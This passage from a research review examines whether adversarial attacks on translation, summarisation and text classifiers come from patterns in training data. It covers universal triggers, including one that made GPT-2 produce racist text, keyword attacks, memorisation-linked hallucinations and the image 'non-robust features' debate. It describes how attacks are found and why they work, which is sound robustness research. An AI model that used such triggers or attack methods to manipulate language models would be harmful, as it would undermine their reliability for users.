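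The experiment used replacements chosen at random from similar words, not a new gradient attack. Training on the altered examples helped even with unaltered text, which mildly supports the view that the original data lacked variety. But most of the benefit came from changing the words that the decoder reads. Attacking the source sentence alone added only 0.15 BLEU on the validation set, while altering the decoder's input alone added 1.18. The experiment is therefore better evidence about recovering from errors in the output than about resisting attacks on the input.

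### Separating new errors from extra training

*A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2025) reports a translation experiment with a control that the inoculation studies lacked. The researchers inserted one grammatical error into each sentence where possible, such as a wrong article, a wrong preposition or a noun with the wrong number. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the faulty sentences and, as the control, another on the clean versions of the same sentences. The table shows how much article errors lowered the quality of English-to-Spanish translations, measured with COMET, a neural score that tracks human judgments better than BLEU.

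| Model | Before fine-tuning | After clean text | After text with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| M2M100 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| mBART | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| NLLB | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

Extra training on clean text barely narrowed the gaps, while training on errors almost closed them. Quality on clean sentences was about the same in both cases. Preposition errors left somewhat larger gaps, between 0.20 and 0.29. The results clearly point to a weakness in the dataset, although the damage was small to begin with and fine-tuning used far more than 100 examples.

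The models' internal vectors support the same conclusion. Issam and colleagues found that the encoder tends to move the vector for a wrong word towards the vector for the right one, and that fine-tuning strengthens this correction. The fine-tuned models relied more on attention components that had made this correction before fine-tuning. Training on errors seems to have built on an existing ability rather than created a new one.

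The main results come from randomly inserted errors, without a new attack designed to find the model's remaining failures. Some of these errors may also produce correct sentences with different meanings. If a model translates "We read the report" and "We read the reports" identically, it has lost the difference between one report and several. A gap close to zero may therefore include some cases where the model has learned to ignore differences in meaning.

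Robustness can also improve without any such training. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, swapped adjacent letters in a growing share of English words and translated the text into French. They estimated that swaps in every word would lower COMET scores by 71 points for the older OPUS model, 22 for NLLB and only 4 for GPT-3.5. The three models' scores on clean text differed by about one point. None of the openly available models in the study was built with techniques designed to improve robustness.

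Broader training data could explain the improvement, which would fit a dataset weakness, but the models also differ in size, design and the number of languages they cover. Size and multilingual coverage are not enough to produce the improvement, since the 1.2-billion-parameter M2M100 degraded nearly as much as OPUS under attack, while the 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB did much better. Isolating the effect of the data would require training the same network separately on each dataset and running a new attack on each copy.

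## Do patterns in the training text explain the attacks?

Patterns in the training text explain some failures well, but there is little evidence that they explain gradient attacks on seq2seq models. The clearest results come from classifiers and from translation failures that researchers found without gradients. For *Seq2Sick*, the only evidence is an observation about which words occur together.

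### "Detectives" and "police"

One *Seq2Sick* attack aimed to put "police" and "arrest" into the headline for a text that began "north korea is entering its fourth winter of chronic food shortages". It changed "korea" to "detectives" and "entering" to "apprehended", and the headline became "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages". Based on examples like this one, Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model has learned which words occur together in the training data but focuses on the wrong part of the input, and they connect this failing to its attention layer.

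This explanation involves both the data and the model, since the link between "detectives" and "police" comes from the training text, while the misplaced focus would be a fault of the network. Summarisation requires that link, so it isn't an accidental pattern. "Police arrest" is a good headline for many stories in which detectives apprehend someone. The example is also weak evidence of misplaced focus, because the new headline follows the altered text almost word for word.

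Another example fits the explanation better. The altered text says that "nordic detectives" had entered an unnamed place. It doesn't mention an arrest, but the model's headline is "nordic police arrest ## in congo", where ## stands for a two-digit number. The model may have added "arrest" because the word often appears in stories about detectives, or because it often follows "police" in headlines. In the second case, the cause would be a pattern among output words, and the inserted word would only have triggered it.

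Cheng and colleagues don't report how often the words occur together or compare them with other pairs of words. Without a comparison, the observation means little, because many unrelated words would occur together by chance. For a rough estimate, suppose that 50,000 input words and 50,000 output words each appear in 38 of the summarisation model's 380,000 training pairs, and that none of them are related. A given input word and a given output word would share $38 \times 38 / 380{,}000 = 0.0038$ training pairs on average. There are 2.5 billion such combinations, so about 9.5 million of them would occur together at least once.

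A useful test would be to compare how often the attack's word pairs appear in the training text with how often other pairs of equally frequent words do. An even better test would be to delete the training examples that link "detectives" to "arrest", retrain the model and run the attack again.

### Words that match a label by chance

*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) offers a theory of how chance associations could make attacks on classifiers possible. In a finite set of reviews, a neutral word such as "definitely" may happen to appear more often in positive reviews than in negative ones. If "certainly" doesn't, an attacker can replace "certainly" with "definitely" to push the classifier towards "positive" without changing the meaning. Kuleshov and colleagues call words like "definitely" spurious tokens.

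Their Proposition 1 estimates how many there are. Suppose a vocabulary contains $V$ words that are equally likely under both labels, each with a probability of at most $p$, and the training set has $D$ tokens. A word is spurious if the logarithm of the ratio between its observed frequencies under the two labels exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. The expected number of spurious words is then

$$V\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)$$

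where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations.

Suppose there are 50,000 neutral words, each with a probability of 0.00001, and the threshold is 0.3, which corresponds to a word being about 35% more frequent under one label. With ten million training tokens, $\sigma$ is about 0.1, so the threshold is three standard deviations away and 0.135% of the words, or about 67, would pass it by chance. With one million tokens, $\sigma$ is about 0.32, so the threshold is less than one standard deviation away and about 8,600 spurious words would pass it.

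The real numbers should be higher. The proposition gives the formula as the expected number, but the proof shows only that it is a lower bound, and the variance in the proof is four times the one in the formula. In ten million tokens, each word appears about 100 times and needs a split of at least 58 to 42 in favour of one label to pass the threshold. As a check, a fair coin lands heads at least 58 times out of 100 in 6.7% of trials, so about 3,300 words would be spurious, not 67. With one million tokens, the corrected variance gives about 15,900 spurious words.

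The result assumes that there are only two labels and that each token is drawn independently of its neighbours, which leaves out grammar and phrases. It also assumes that the classifier learns the chance associations, so that inserting a spurious word raises the wrong label's score by at least $\gamma$. This last assumption holds automatically for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up these log ratios, but a neural network might not learn weak associations.

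Kuleshov and colleagues tested their attack on several kinds of classifier. Replacing about 10% of the words with similar ones cut an LSTM's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 94.7% to 33.2%, while random replacements left it at 94.5%. The adversarial texts also fooled other classifiers to a moderate degree, as expected if the cause lies in their shared training data. But these results don't show that the harmful associations arose by chance. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that a word can be linked to a label for real reasons. For example, "awfully" appears in both "awfully great" and "awfully bad", but it may be more common in one kind of review than the other.

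One of their own experiments is hard to explain by chance. They trained an LSTM to distinguish stretches of mouse genes from scrambled versions, then replaced codons (groups of three DNA letters) with others that produce the same protein, and accuracy fell from 94.6% to 8.9%. There are only 64 codons, and the training set had 100,000 sequences. If each sequence had just ten codons and all codons were about equally common, a threshold of 0.3 would be almost 19 standard deviations away, and no codon would be spurious by chance. The network may have relied on longer patterns, of which there are many more. It may also have learned that real genes use some equivalent codons more often than others, which is a real pattern in the data.

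The theory, which was stated for two labels, is hard to apply to seq2seq models for three reasons. First, treating the presence of each output word as a separate label leads to the 2.5 billion combinations calculated earlier, most of them with tiny counts. Second, the decoder chooses each word based on the words it has already written, so the theory would need to measure associations between an input word and the next output word in a given context. Third, chance associations may be much weaker than genuine ones. A translation model's training data may contain thousands of examples of "helps" translated as "hilft", and a few accidental pairings with "verhaftet" would hardly outweigh them.

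### Rare substitutes

In the formula, $\sigma$ grows as $p$ shrinks, so rare words are the most likely to be spurious. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) found that attacks on sentiment classifiers do tend to replace common words with rarer ones. They tested four attacks that replace words with synonyms or similar words on a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa. The classifier's accuracy was 93.4% before the attacks. The table shows the words' typical frequencies in the training set of IMDb film reviews, converted from average logarithms.

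| Attack | Replaced word | Substitute | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, random synonyms | 2,000 | 30 | 87.3% |
| Random words, most damaging synonyms | 2,000 | 37 | 41.5% |
| Genetic search | 670 | 40 | 47.7% |
| Words and synonyms ranked by damage | 990 | 81 | 41.0% |

The random baseline has the largest drop in word frequency and does the least damage. Common words mostly have rarer synonyms, so almost any attack that uses a thesaurus will make a text's vocabulary rarer. The attacks in the first two rows both randomly choose which words to replace and use substitutes of about the same rarity, but choosing the most damaging synonym lowers accuracy by 52 percentage points instead of 6. Rarity alone therefore explains little of the damage, though it may still be necessary if the harmful words are a small group among the rare ones.

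Mozes and colleagues used the pattern to build a defence that replaces rare words with more common synonyms. The defence raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 41.0% to 75.4%. This doesn't show that rarity is the cause, because the defence often restores the original word. In one example, an attack changed "smart sweet and playful" to "impertinent odoriferous and playful", and the defence restored both original words.

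A more direct test allowed only substitutes as common as the original words. The attacks became much weaker, but Mozes and colleagues point out that this restriction also left fewer candidates to choose from. Removing the same number of candidates at random would show how much of the drop came from having fewer candidates. All of these results concern classifiers, and a translation model may also never have learned what a rare word means.

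### Triggers and accidental patterns

The strongest link between an attack and a model's training data comes from the universal triggers of Wallace and colleagues. They also used single-word triggers to attack models trained on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. Adding "nobody" to the start of each hypothesis cut one model's accuracy on true hypotheses from 89.5% to 0.03%.

To compare the triggers with the data, they ranked words by pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

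$$\text{PMI}(w,l) = \log\frac{p(w,l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}$$

This score is zero if word $w$ and label $l$ occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. "Nobody" had the highest score for "contradiction" of any word. The other triggers also ranked high for the labels they produced.

Wallace and colleagues then skipped the gradient search and added words with a high PMI for "contradiction". On true hypotheses, one model's accuracy fell from about 89% to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". The result for "tv" is the most telling because "tv" doesn't contradict anything, whereas adding "no" or "nobody" can change what a sentence means, so "contradiction" may sometimes be right. The models had learned an accidental pattern in the dataset that can be found just by counting words.

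Chance in a finite sample is unlikely to explain effects this large. Kuleshov and colleagues also estimate how many spurious words an attacker must add to change a prediction. For a text with ten informative words, each with a log ratio of 1 in favour of the right label, their formula gives about 26 insertions with ten million training tokens and the other values as before. On SNLI, one word was enough. The way people wrote the sentences probably left systematic patterns, which would persist in a larger dataset collected in the same way.

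Word counts did not explain attacks on models trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The triggers made these models give a chosen answer, such as "new york" for any "where" question. Wallace and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find which words tend to appear within four tokens of the right answer for each type of question. "Because" ranked highest before answers to "why" questions, and the trigger for "why" contained it. But the trigger for "who" questions contained "how", which never appeared in the four tokens before an answer to a "who" question. Of twenty triggers made from high-PMI words, the best was only slightly better than adding the target answer alone.

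Another experiment points to a shortcut that PMI can't detect. When Wallace and colleagues reduced every question to its question word, the triggers succeeded 100% of the time for "who", "when" and "where" and 96% for "why". With full questions, they had succeeded between 32% and 48% of the time against the same model. The model seems to select text mainly by its type, such as a place for "where", and to rely less on the rest of the question. The cause could be a dataset in which the question word is usually enough to find the answer, or a network that tends to learn simple rules.

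These models choose a label or copy a passage, so none of the PMI results concern seq2seq output. Wallace and colleagues also found a trigger that made the language model GPT-2 write racist text. They describe the trigger as nonsensical and did not trace it to particular training data.

### One extra word, and the translation collapses

The best evidence for seq2seq models concerns hallucinations, translations that have little or nothing to do with the source. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) distinguishes natural hallucinations from hallucinations under perturbation, in which a slight change to the input makes the model hallucinate on a sentence it had translated much better.

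Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues produced such failures by inserting a single token into German sentences (*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, 2018). According to *Hallucination*, an online summary of the experiment, they tried common, medium-frequency and rare tokens, as well as punctuation, in several positions. They used only sentences that the model had translated reasonably well, and counted a hallucination if the new translation shared almost no words with the old one. An LSTM model hallucinated on 73% of sentences with greedy decoding and 48% with beam search. A small transformer hallucinated on about 15%.

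These failures are easier to interpret than most of the successful attacks in *Seq2Sick*. An extra common word may make a sentence ungrammatical, but a correct translation would still relate to the rest of the sentence. Other small changes also cause such failures. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) reports 1,307 English-to-Chinese hallucinations caused by insertions, 623 caused by misspellings and 270 caused by capitalising the first letters of some words.

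Agarwal and colleagues reduced hallucinations significantly by adding an altered copy of every sentence to the training data. According to the summary, this helped mainly against the token types and positions the model had seen in training. Like the experiments on spelling noise, this suggests that the weakness comes from the dataset, and that training on one kind of edit removes it only for that kind. It doesn't explain why only some sentences collapse.

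Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, propose that the sentences most likely to collapse are those the model has memorised. They measured memorisation by what happens when a sentence pair is missing from the training data. *Memorisation Cartography* (2023) writes this measure as

$$\text{CM}(x,y) = p_{\text{with}}(y \mid x) - p_{\text{without}}(y \mid x)$$

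where the two terms are the probabilities of the reference translation $y$ under a model trained with the pair and a model trained without it. A high value means that the model can translate the sentence only if it has already seen the answer.

Raunak and colleagues used chrF instead of probability. They trained ten transformers on a collection of 160,000 German-English pairs from translated talks, giving each model a different random subset of about 101,000. For each pair, they compared the average chrF score of the models that had seen it with the average of those that hadn't. They took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random others, and put each of 30 common tokens at the start of every sentence.

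| Measure of memorisation | Memorised sentences that collapsed | Random sentences that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 51 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| BLEU | 42 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Exact match with the reference | 8 of 100 | 4 of 100 |

With chrF, the memorised sentences collapsed 431 times in total and the random ones once. With exact matching, the difference shrinks to 8 against 4, which could easily be chance. Raunak and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of exact matching, which gives no credit for a nearly perfect translation.

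By definition, a model that hasn't seen a memorised pair in training translates its source sentence badly. One possible explanation for the main result is that an extra token at the start stops the model from recognising the sentence, so it produces the translation it would have given without the pair.

Memorised sentences are unusual in other ways, which may confound the comparison. One of the most memorised was "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", which the reference translates as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". Others consisted of arithmetic or repeated commands. Such sentences might be fragile even if the model hadn't memorised them, and short outputs can more easily lose every word they shared with the old translation. A stricter test would compare memorised sentences with others of similar length and style. Also, the experiment altered training sentences, whereas *Seq2Sick* attacks text from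 outside the training set.

Attention also differed between the two groups. In the decoder's last layer, it was concentrated on fewer words for memorised sentences, with 35% on the last source token, compared with 25% for random sentences. Cheng and colleagues treated badly placed attention as a fault of the model. Here it occurs with particular training examples, so it may result from what the model learned from them. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) emphasises the network more, linking hallucinations to poor encoder embeddings and vulnerable attention between decoder and encoder. But locating a failure inside a network doesn't show whether the design or the data caused it.

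### Planting the pattern

Raunak and colleagues also deliberately changed the training data, which provides stronger evidence of cause. They added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to the original 160,000, in different arrangements, and tested each model on 21 unaltered sentences.

| Mismatched pairs added | Failure counted | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either kind | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
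| Different sources, different translations | Unrelated output | 7 of 21 | 3 of 21 |
| Different sources, the same 21 translations | Unrelated output | 9 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| The same 21 sources, different translations | Repeated phrases | 16 of 21 | 10 of 21 |

The models in the last row were trained on each test sentence with 1,000 conflicting translations, so their failures are unsurprising. The third row is more relevant to attacks because its models were never trained on the test sentences, but were trained on others from the same source paired with 21 stock translations. In eight of the nine German-to-English failures, the output was an exact copy of a translation from the training data. The model had learned an accidental link between a type of text and a fixed output, and applied it to new sentences.

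Ordinary tests would have missed the problem, since BLEU on the standard German-to-English test set was between 33.3 and 34.0 for the models trained with added noise and 33.7 for the one trained without it. The hallucination test had only 21 sentences, the effect of the stock translations was much weaker from English to German, and nobody attacked these models by altering their inputs. The experiment shows that bad training pairs can cause hallucinations, but not that they cause the collapses after a one-word insertion.

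### Memorised pairs in larger models

In *Finding Memo*, Raunak and Menezes (2022) looked for memorisation in a transformer trained on 48.2 million English-German pairs. To avoid the compute needed to train many models of this size, they counted a pair as memorised if the model wrote the exact training translation after reading no more than three-quarters of the source. They found 520 such pairs among about 208,000, and many of the 520 were noisy translations of formulaic text.

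The training data paired "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" with "Warum in Peru studieren?" ("Why study in Peru?"), which omits "Spanish Courses". The model gave the same incomplete translation when "Spanish" was changed to "University", "Short" or "Summer". When "Why" was changed to "You", it translated the whole text. Across all 520 pairs, the output stayed the same for 52% of single-word changes near the end of the source, 17% of changes nearer the start and 8% of changes to the first word.

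This is almost the reverse of a hallucination under perturbation. The model fails because its output doesn't change when the input does, and a small edit can improve the translation. Adding an exclamation mark to the start of the source changed the translation for 339 of the 520 pairs, and average estimated quality rose from 55 to 84. Both kinds of failure fit the idea that the start of a sentence triggers a memorised output. An edit that disrupts the trigger can then make the translation better or worse, depending on how good the memorised one was.

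Raunak and Menezes then fine-tuned the model on the new translations, mixed with ordinary training pairs. Estimated quality on the memorised sources rose from 55 to 69, and BLEU on the standard test set rose slightly, from 32.9 to 33.5. Fine-tuning on different data therefore removed part of the failure, so that part was a weakness of the dataset. Google's and Microsoft's public translators also mistranslated some of the memorised inputs, perhaps because their training data contained similar text.

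*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) traces such errors from one model to another. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from translations written by a larger "teacher" instead of from the original references. Compared with models of the same size trained on the original data, students had a 57% higher rate of memorisation by the three-quarters test. They also produced 31% more translations that got stuck repeating a phrase, though this figure varied widely between language pairs. One student learned to add the web address "AmarillasLatinas.net" to a translation even when the source ended before the address.

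As a remedy, they briefly fine-tuned each teacher on 500,000 high-quality pairs before it generated the student's training data. As a control, they used 500,000 random pairs instead. Repetitive translations fell by 59% in students whose teachers were fine-tuned on the high-quality pairs, but rose by 10% with the random pairs. Both kinds of teacher received the same amount of extra training, so the difference came from the quality of the data. BLEU hardly changed with the high-quality pairs.

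Research on language models that simply continue a text supports the same conclusion. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that adding or removing one heavily memorised training example can drastically change some predictions, usually for text that closely overlaps with the example. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives the account closest to Cheng and colleagues' observation. It traces many false statements to a short part of the prompt that the model associates too strongly with a wrong answer. In one case, GPT-4o relied on a shorter phrase that was more common in the training data and ignored the rest of the question. An attacker who inserts "detectives" to get "arrest" may be exploiting the same kind of association, but testing this would require measuring the association in the training text and then removing it.

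## Does the account of image attacks as features of the data carry over to text?

The account probably carries over to text in part, but nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle this. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image attacks exploit patterns that predict the right label but that people can't see. In their main experiment, a network learned to recognise ordinary photographs from a training set in which the labels looked wrong. Later work suggests that the account explains many image attacks but not all. It is harder to apply to text because readers can see every changed word and a translation has no single label.

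### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that for some $\rho > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every input, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

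$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary inputs, but its worst-case average is negative.

For example, if a feature is always 1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of images, its average product with the label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an attacker can flip the feature in every image, the worst-case average is −1 and the feature is non-robust. If the attacker can flip it in only a tenth of the images, it still matches the label in at least 80%, so the worst-case average is 0.6 and the feature is robust.

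Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that helps it predict the label. A faint texture may predict the label "dog" as well as the ears and tail do. On this account, an attack adds the texture of a frog to the image of a dog and leaves the ears and tail unchanged.

The texture also predicts the label in new photographs, so collecting more photographs would not remove it. It therefore isn't quite a dataset weakness in the sense of a gap or an accidental pattern. It counts as a weakness only because people have decided that such a small change shouldn't matter.

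### Learning from labels that look wrong

The main experiment has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and use a projected gradient attack to alter the image until the classifier assigns it to that class.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
4. Train a new classifier on the altered images and new labels only, then test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

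The changes were tiny. On CIFAR10, the attack could move an image by a total distance of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image, that changes each pixel value by about 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other. The rule moved each class to the next, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". They ran both versions on CIFAR10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a few broad classes. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images.

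| Training set | CIFAR10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result with fixed targets is more informative. A classifier that learned from the visible shapes would label an ordinary cat "deer" and get nearly every image wrong. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR10. The new classifier reached 43.7%, so it must have learned what deer look like from pictures of cats in which the attack's alteration was the only trace of deer.

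This result suggests that the attack relied on features of the data, because the new classifier was trained from scratch. If the attack had exploited an accident in the first classifier's weights, training on the attacked images would not have helped the new classifier recognize ordinary photographs. The result also fits how attacks transfer between models. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the designs that learned most from them were also the ones the first classifier's adversarial examples fooled most often.

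The version with random targets is weaker evidence. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier on the relabelled CIFAR10 images using only robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy, so small alterations can carry some visible information too. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The leak looks larger when compared with the 63.3% for CIFAR10. The same test with fixed targets gave 6.8%, which is worse than guessing.

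A network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019), a briefly trained network misclassified 18,768 of the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images. A new network trained only on those images, with the first network's wrong answers as labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace sees both this result and the one with altered images as a form of distillation. Ilyas and colleagues reply that distillation of this kind works only if the first network's features are useful. If the first network labels a horse on grass a "frog", the new network learns that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which is often true.

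### Attacks with nothing to teach

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool one network without using features that others share. The attack minimises

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where $f$ is the network under attack, $t$ the target class, $y$ the correct class and $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ are ten other networks trained for the same task. The sum rewards changes that leave the other networks' answers correct. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR10 with fixed targets, allowing each pixel to change by 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

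| Attack | Also fools a new network | Accuracy after relabelling | Answers that follow the false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary projected gradient | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| With the ten other networks | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The last column counts answers such as "deer" for an ordinary cat. With the new attack, the classifier learned almost nothing but the false rule. Even with the ordinary attack, it learned the false rule better than the true one under this limit on the changes, but the order was reversed under a different limit.

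One objection is that the sum also makes each cat look more cat-like to other networks, which might itself teach a classifier to call cats "deer". In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) ran a version with random targets, so that extra cat features couldn't indicate any particular wrong label. Accuracy was still only 11.3%, compared with 62.0% for the ordinary attack.

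Nakkiran also shows that a network can be fragile even when the data have no hidden patterns. The network had to distinguish black squares from white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, but a large network trained until it fitted nearly every label misclassified images after changes of 0.01. The same network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data. The fragility therefore required both wrong labels and a network that memorised them. Mismatched sentence pairs and memorisation may combine in a similar way in translation.

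Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for other causes, so the dispute is mostly about how common each cause is. Crawford and colleagues estimate this by running the original and altered images through four other copies of the network. If the copies' outputs hardly change, they call the example an "adversarial bug", a flaw of one network. Their score divides the change in the copies' outputs by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. Strong attacks mostly use features that the networks share, but bugs are common among weaker ones. On CIFAR10, the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.10 was 39.6% when each pixel could change by up to 3, 14.5% at a limit of 5 and 0.2% at 8.

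The two kinds also respond differently to sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights shift slightly. It cut the share of bugs at a limit of 3 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but did not increase the change needed to manipulate shared features. The bugs look like a weakness of the model, since a different training method reduced them with the same data.

### Are these patterns real features?

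In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object to the word "features". They used several methods that need no labels to train networks on images that kept only the non-robust features, then tested how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned. On Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary training with labels kept 64.5% of the accuracy it reached on natural images. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, kept 14.1%, and contrastive learning, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same image, kept 7.4%.

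Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit supervised learning, in which a model trains on pairs of inputs and correct outputs. Requiring features to be useful in other kinds of learning as well is a stricter test than requiring them to predict the label, which non-robust features still do. The objection would matter less for seq2seq models than it may seem, because their training is supervised.

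Another finding is stronger evidence against the idea that better data would be enough to make a classifier robust. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set from the features of an adversarially trained network, and reported that ordinary training on it gave a robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the classifier kept 42.2% accuracy at a pixel limit of 3 but only 2.0% at a limit of 8, where the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. They found that non-robust features had re-emerged in the new classifier.

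### Features that share dimensions

A more recent proposal concerns how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't at right angles, an arrangement known as superposition. The price is interference. If feature $i$ has direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ (of length 1) and strength $a_i$, then the network's reading of feature $j$ is

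$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}\mathbf{v}_i)$$

Suppose four classes share two dimensions, with A pointing right, B up, C left and D down. An input has evidence of 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B and none for the others, so the network chooses A. If an attacker adds 0.3 of evidence for C, the network's score for A falls to 0.7 because C points the opposite way. The network now chooses B, even though the attacker changed only the evidence for C and the input still has more evidence for A than for any other class.

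Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small networks that had to pick the class with the most evidence. The attacks closely matched the direction the theory predicts, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is limited evidence for the theory, because in a linear network the gradient of the gap between two classes is the predicted direction, so a gradient attack could hardly move in any other. A better test gave the network as many dimensions as classes, so that it did not need superposition. All 1,000 attempted attacks on that network failed.

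The theory also offers a reason why attacks transfer between networks. When the classes in the training data were unrelated, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

The evidence from image classifiers is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues predicted how an attack that turns a truck into a car would also raise or lower the scores of other classes. When CIFAR10's ten classes were squeezed into two dimensions, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89. With ten dimensions it was only 0.16, but the attacks still worked, so something other than superposition must explain most of those. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

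Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their small networks, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. In a full-sized image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, which they had to measure indirectly. They attribute the relabelling result to interfering combinations of useful features in the alterations.

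Features are certainly crowded in language models too. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 dimensions. But an attacker can't add a fraction of a feature to text. Each new word adds several features at once, and the attacker has to find a word whose features interfere in the right way. None of these experiments tested whether attacks on text work like this.

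### What changes with words

A non-robust feature of text is always visible, but readers may rightly ignore it. The best example is the trigger word "tv" in SNLI, which fits the definition because it helps predict "contradiction" in that dataset and an attacker can add it to any sentence. The spurious tokens of Kuleshov and colleagues don't fit, because a link that arose by chance in one sample would not help with prediction on new text.

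Whether a feature counts as non-robust depends heavily on which changes the attacker may make. For images, a small limit on the change to each pixel usually keeps the correct label the same. If an attacker on text may replace any one word, then "the sentence contains 'helps'" is a non-robust feature for predicting "hilft", since one swap removes it, even though a translator should use that feature. The account makes sense for text only if the permitted changes preserve meaning, and the attacks on translation often change it.

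The account also explains attacks with some goals better than others. The relabelling experiment concerns attacks that push an image towards a particular wrong class, much as a keyword attack pushes a translation towards a particular word. An attack meant only to make the translation bad may not need any misleading pattern. The random typos that ruined the character-level translations, for example, probably just destroyed information the model needed.

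Some research on text assumes the account is correct. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, say that earlier studies have shown that non-robust features cause adversarial examples, and they train text classifiers to filter these features out. The classifiers became more robust, which fits the account, but a filter that made a classifier less sensitive to single words might help even if adversarial examples had another cause.

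### The nearest experiments on text

No published study appears to have run the relabelling experiment on text, for either classification or translation. Adversarial training, as in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), instead keeps the original labels on the altered texts, so the new model never has to learn from the alteration.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this account on text in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They used gradients to search for strings that look like gibberish to people but that language models can turn back into the original text. They then fine-tuned models on 1,000 instructions rewritten this way, paired with the original answers, and tested them on ordinary questions. The table shows average scores on MixEval, a collection of question sets.

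| Instructions used in fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.7 | 60.5 | 76.0 |
| Unreadable | 54.7 | 60.5 | 74.8 |
| None | 51.6 | 58.2 | 63.1 |
| Random tokens | 49.9 | 52.6 | 62.7 |

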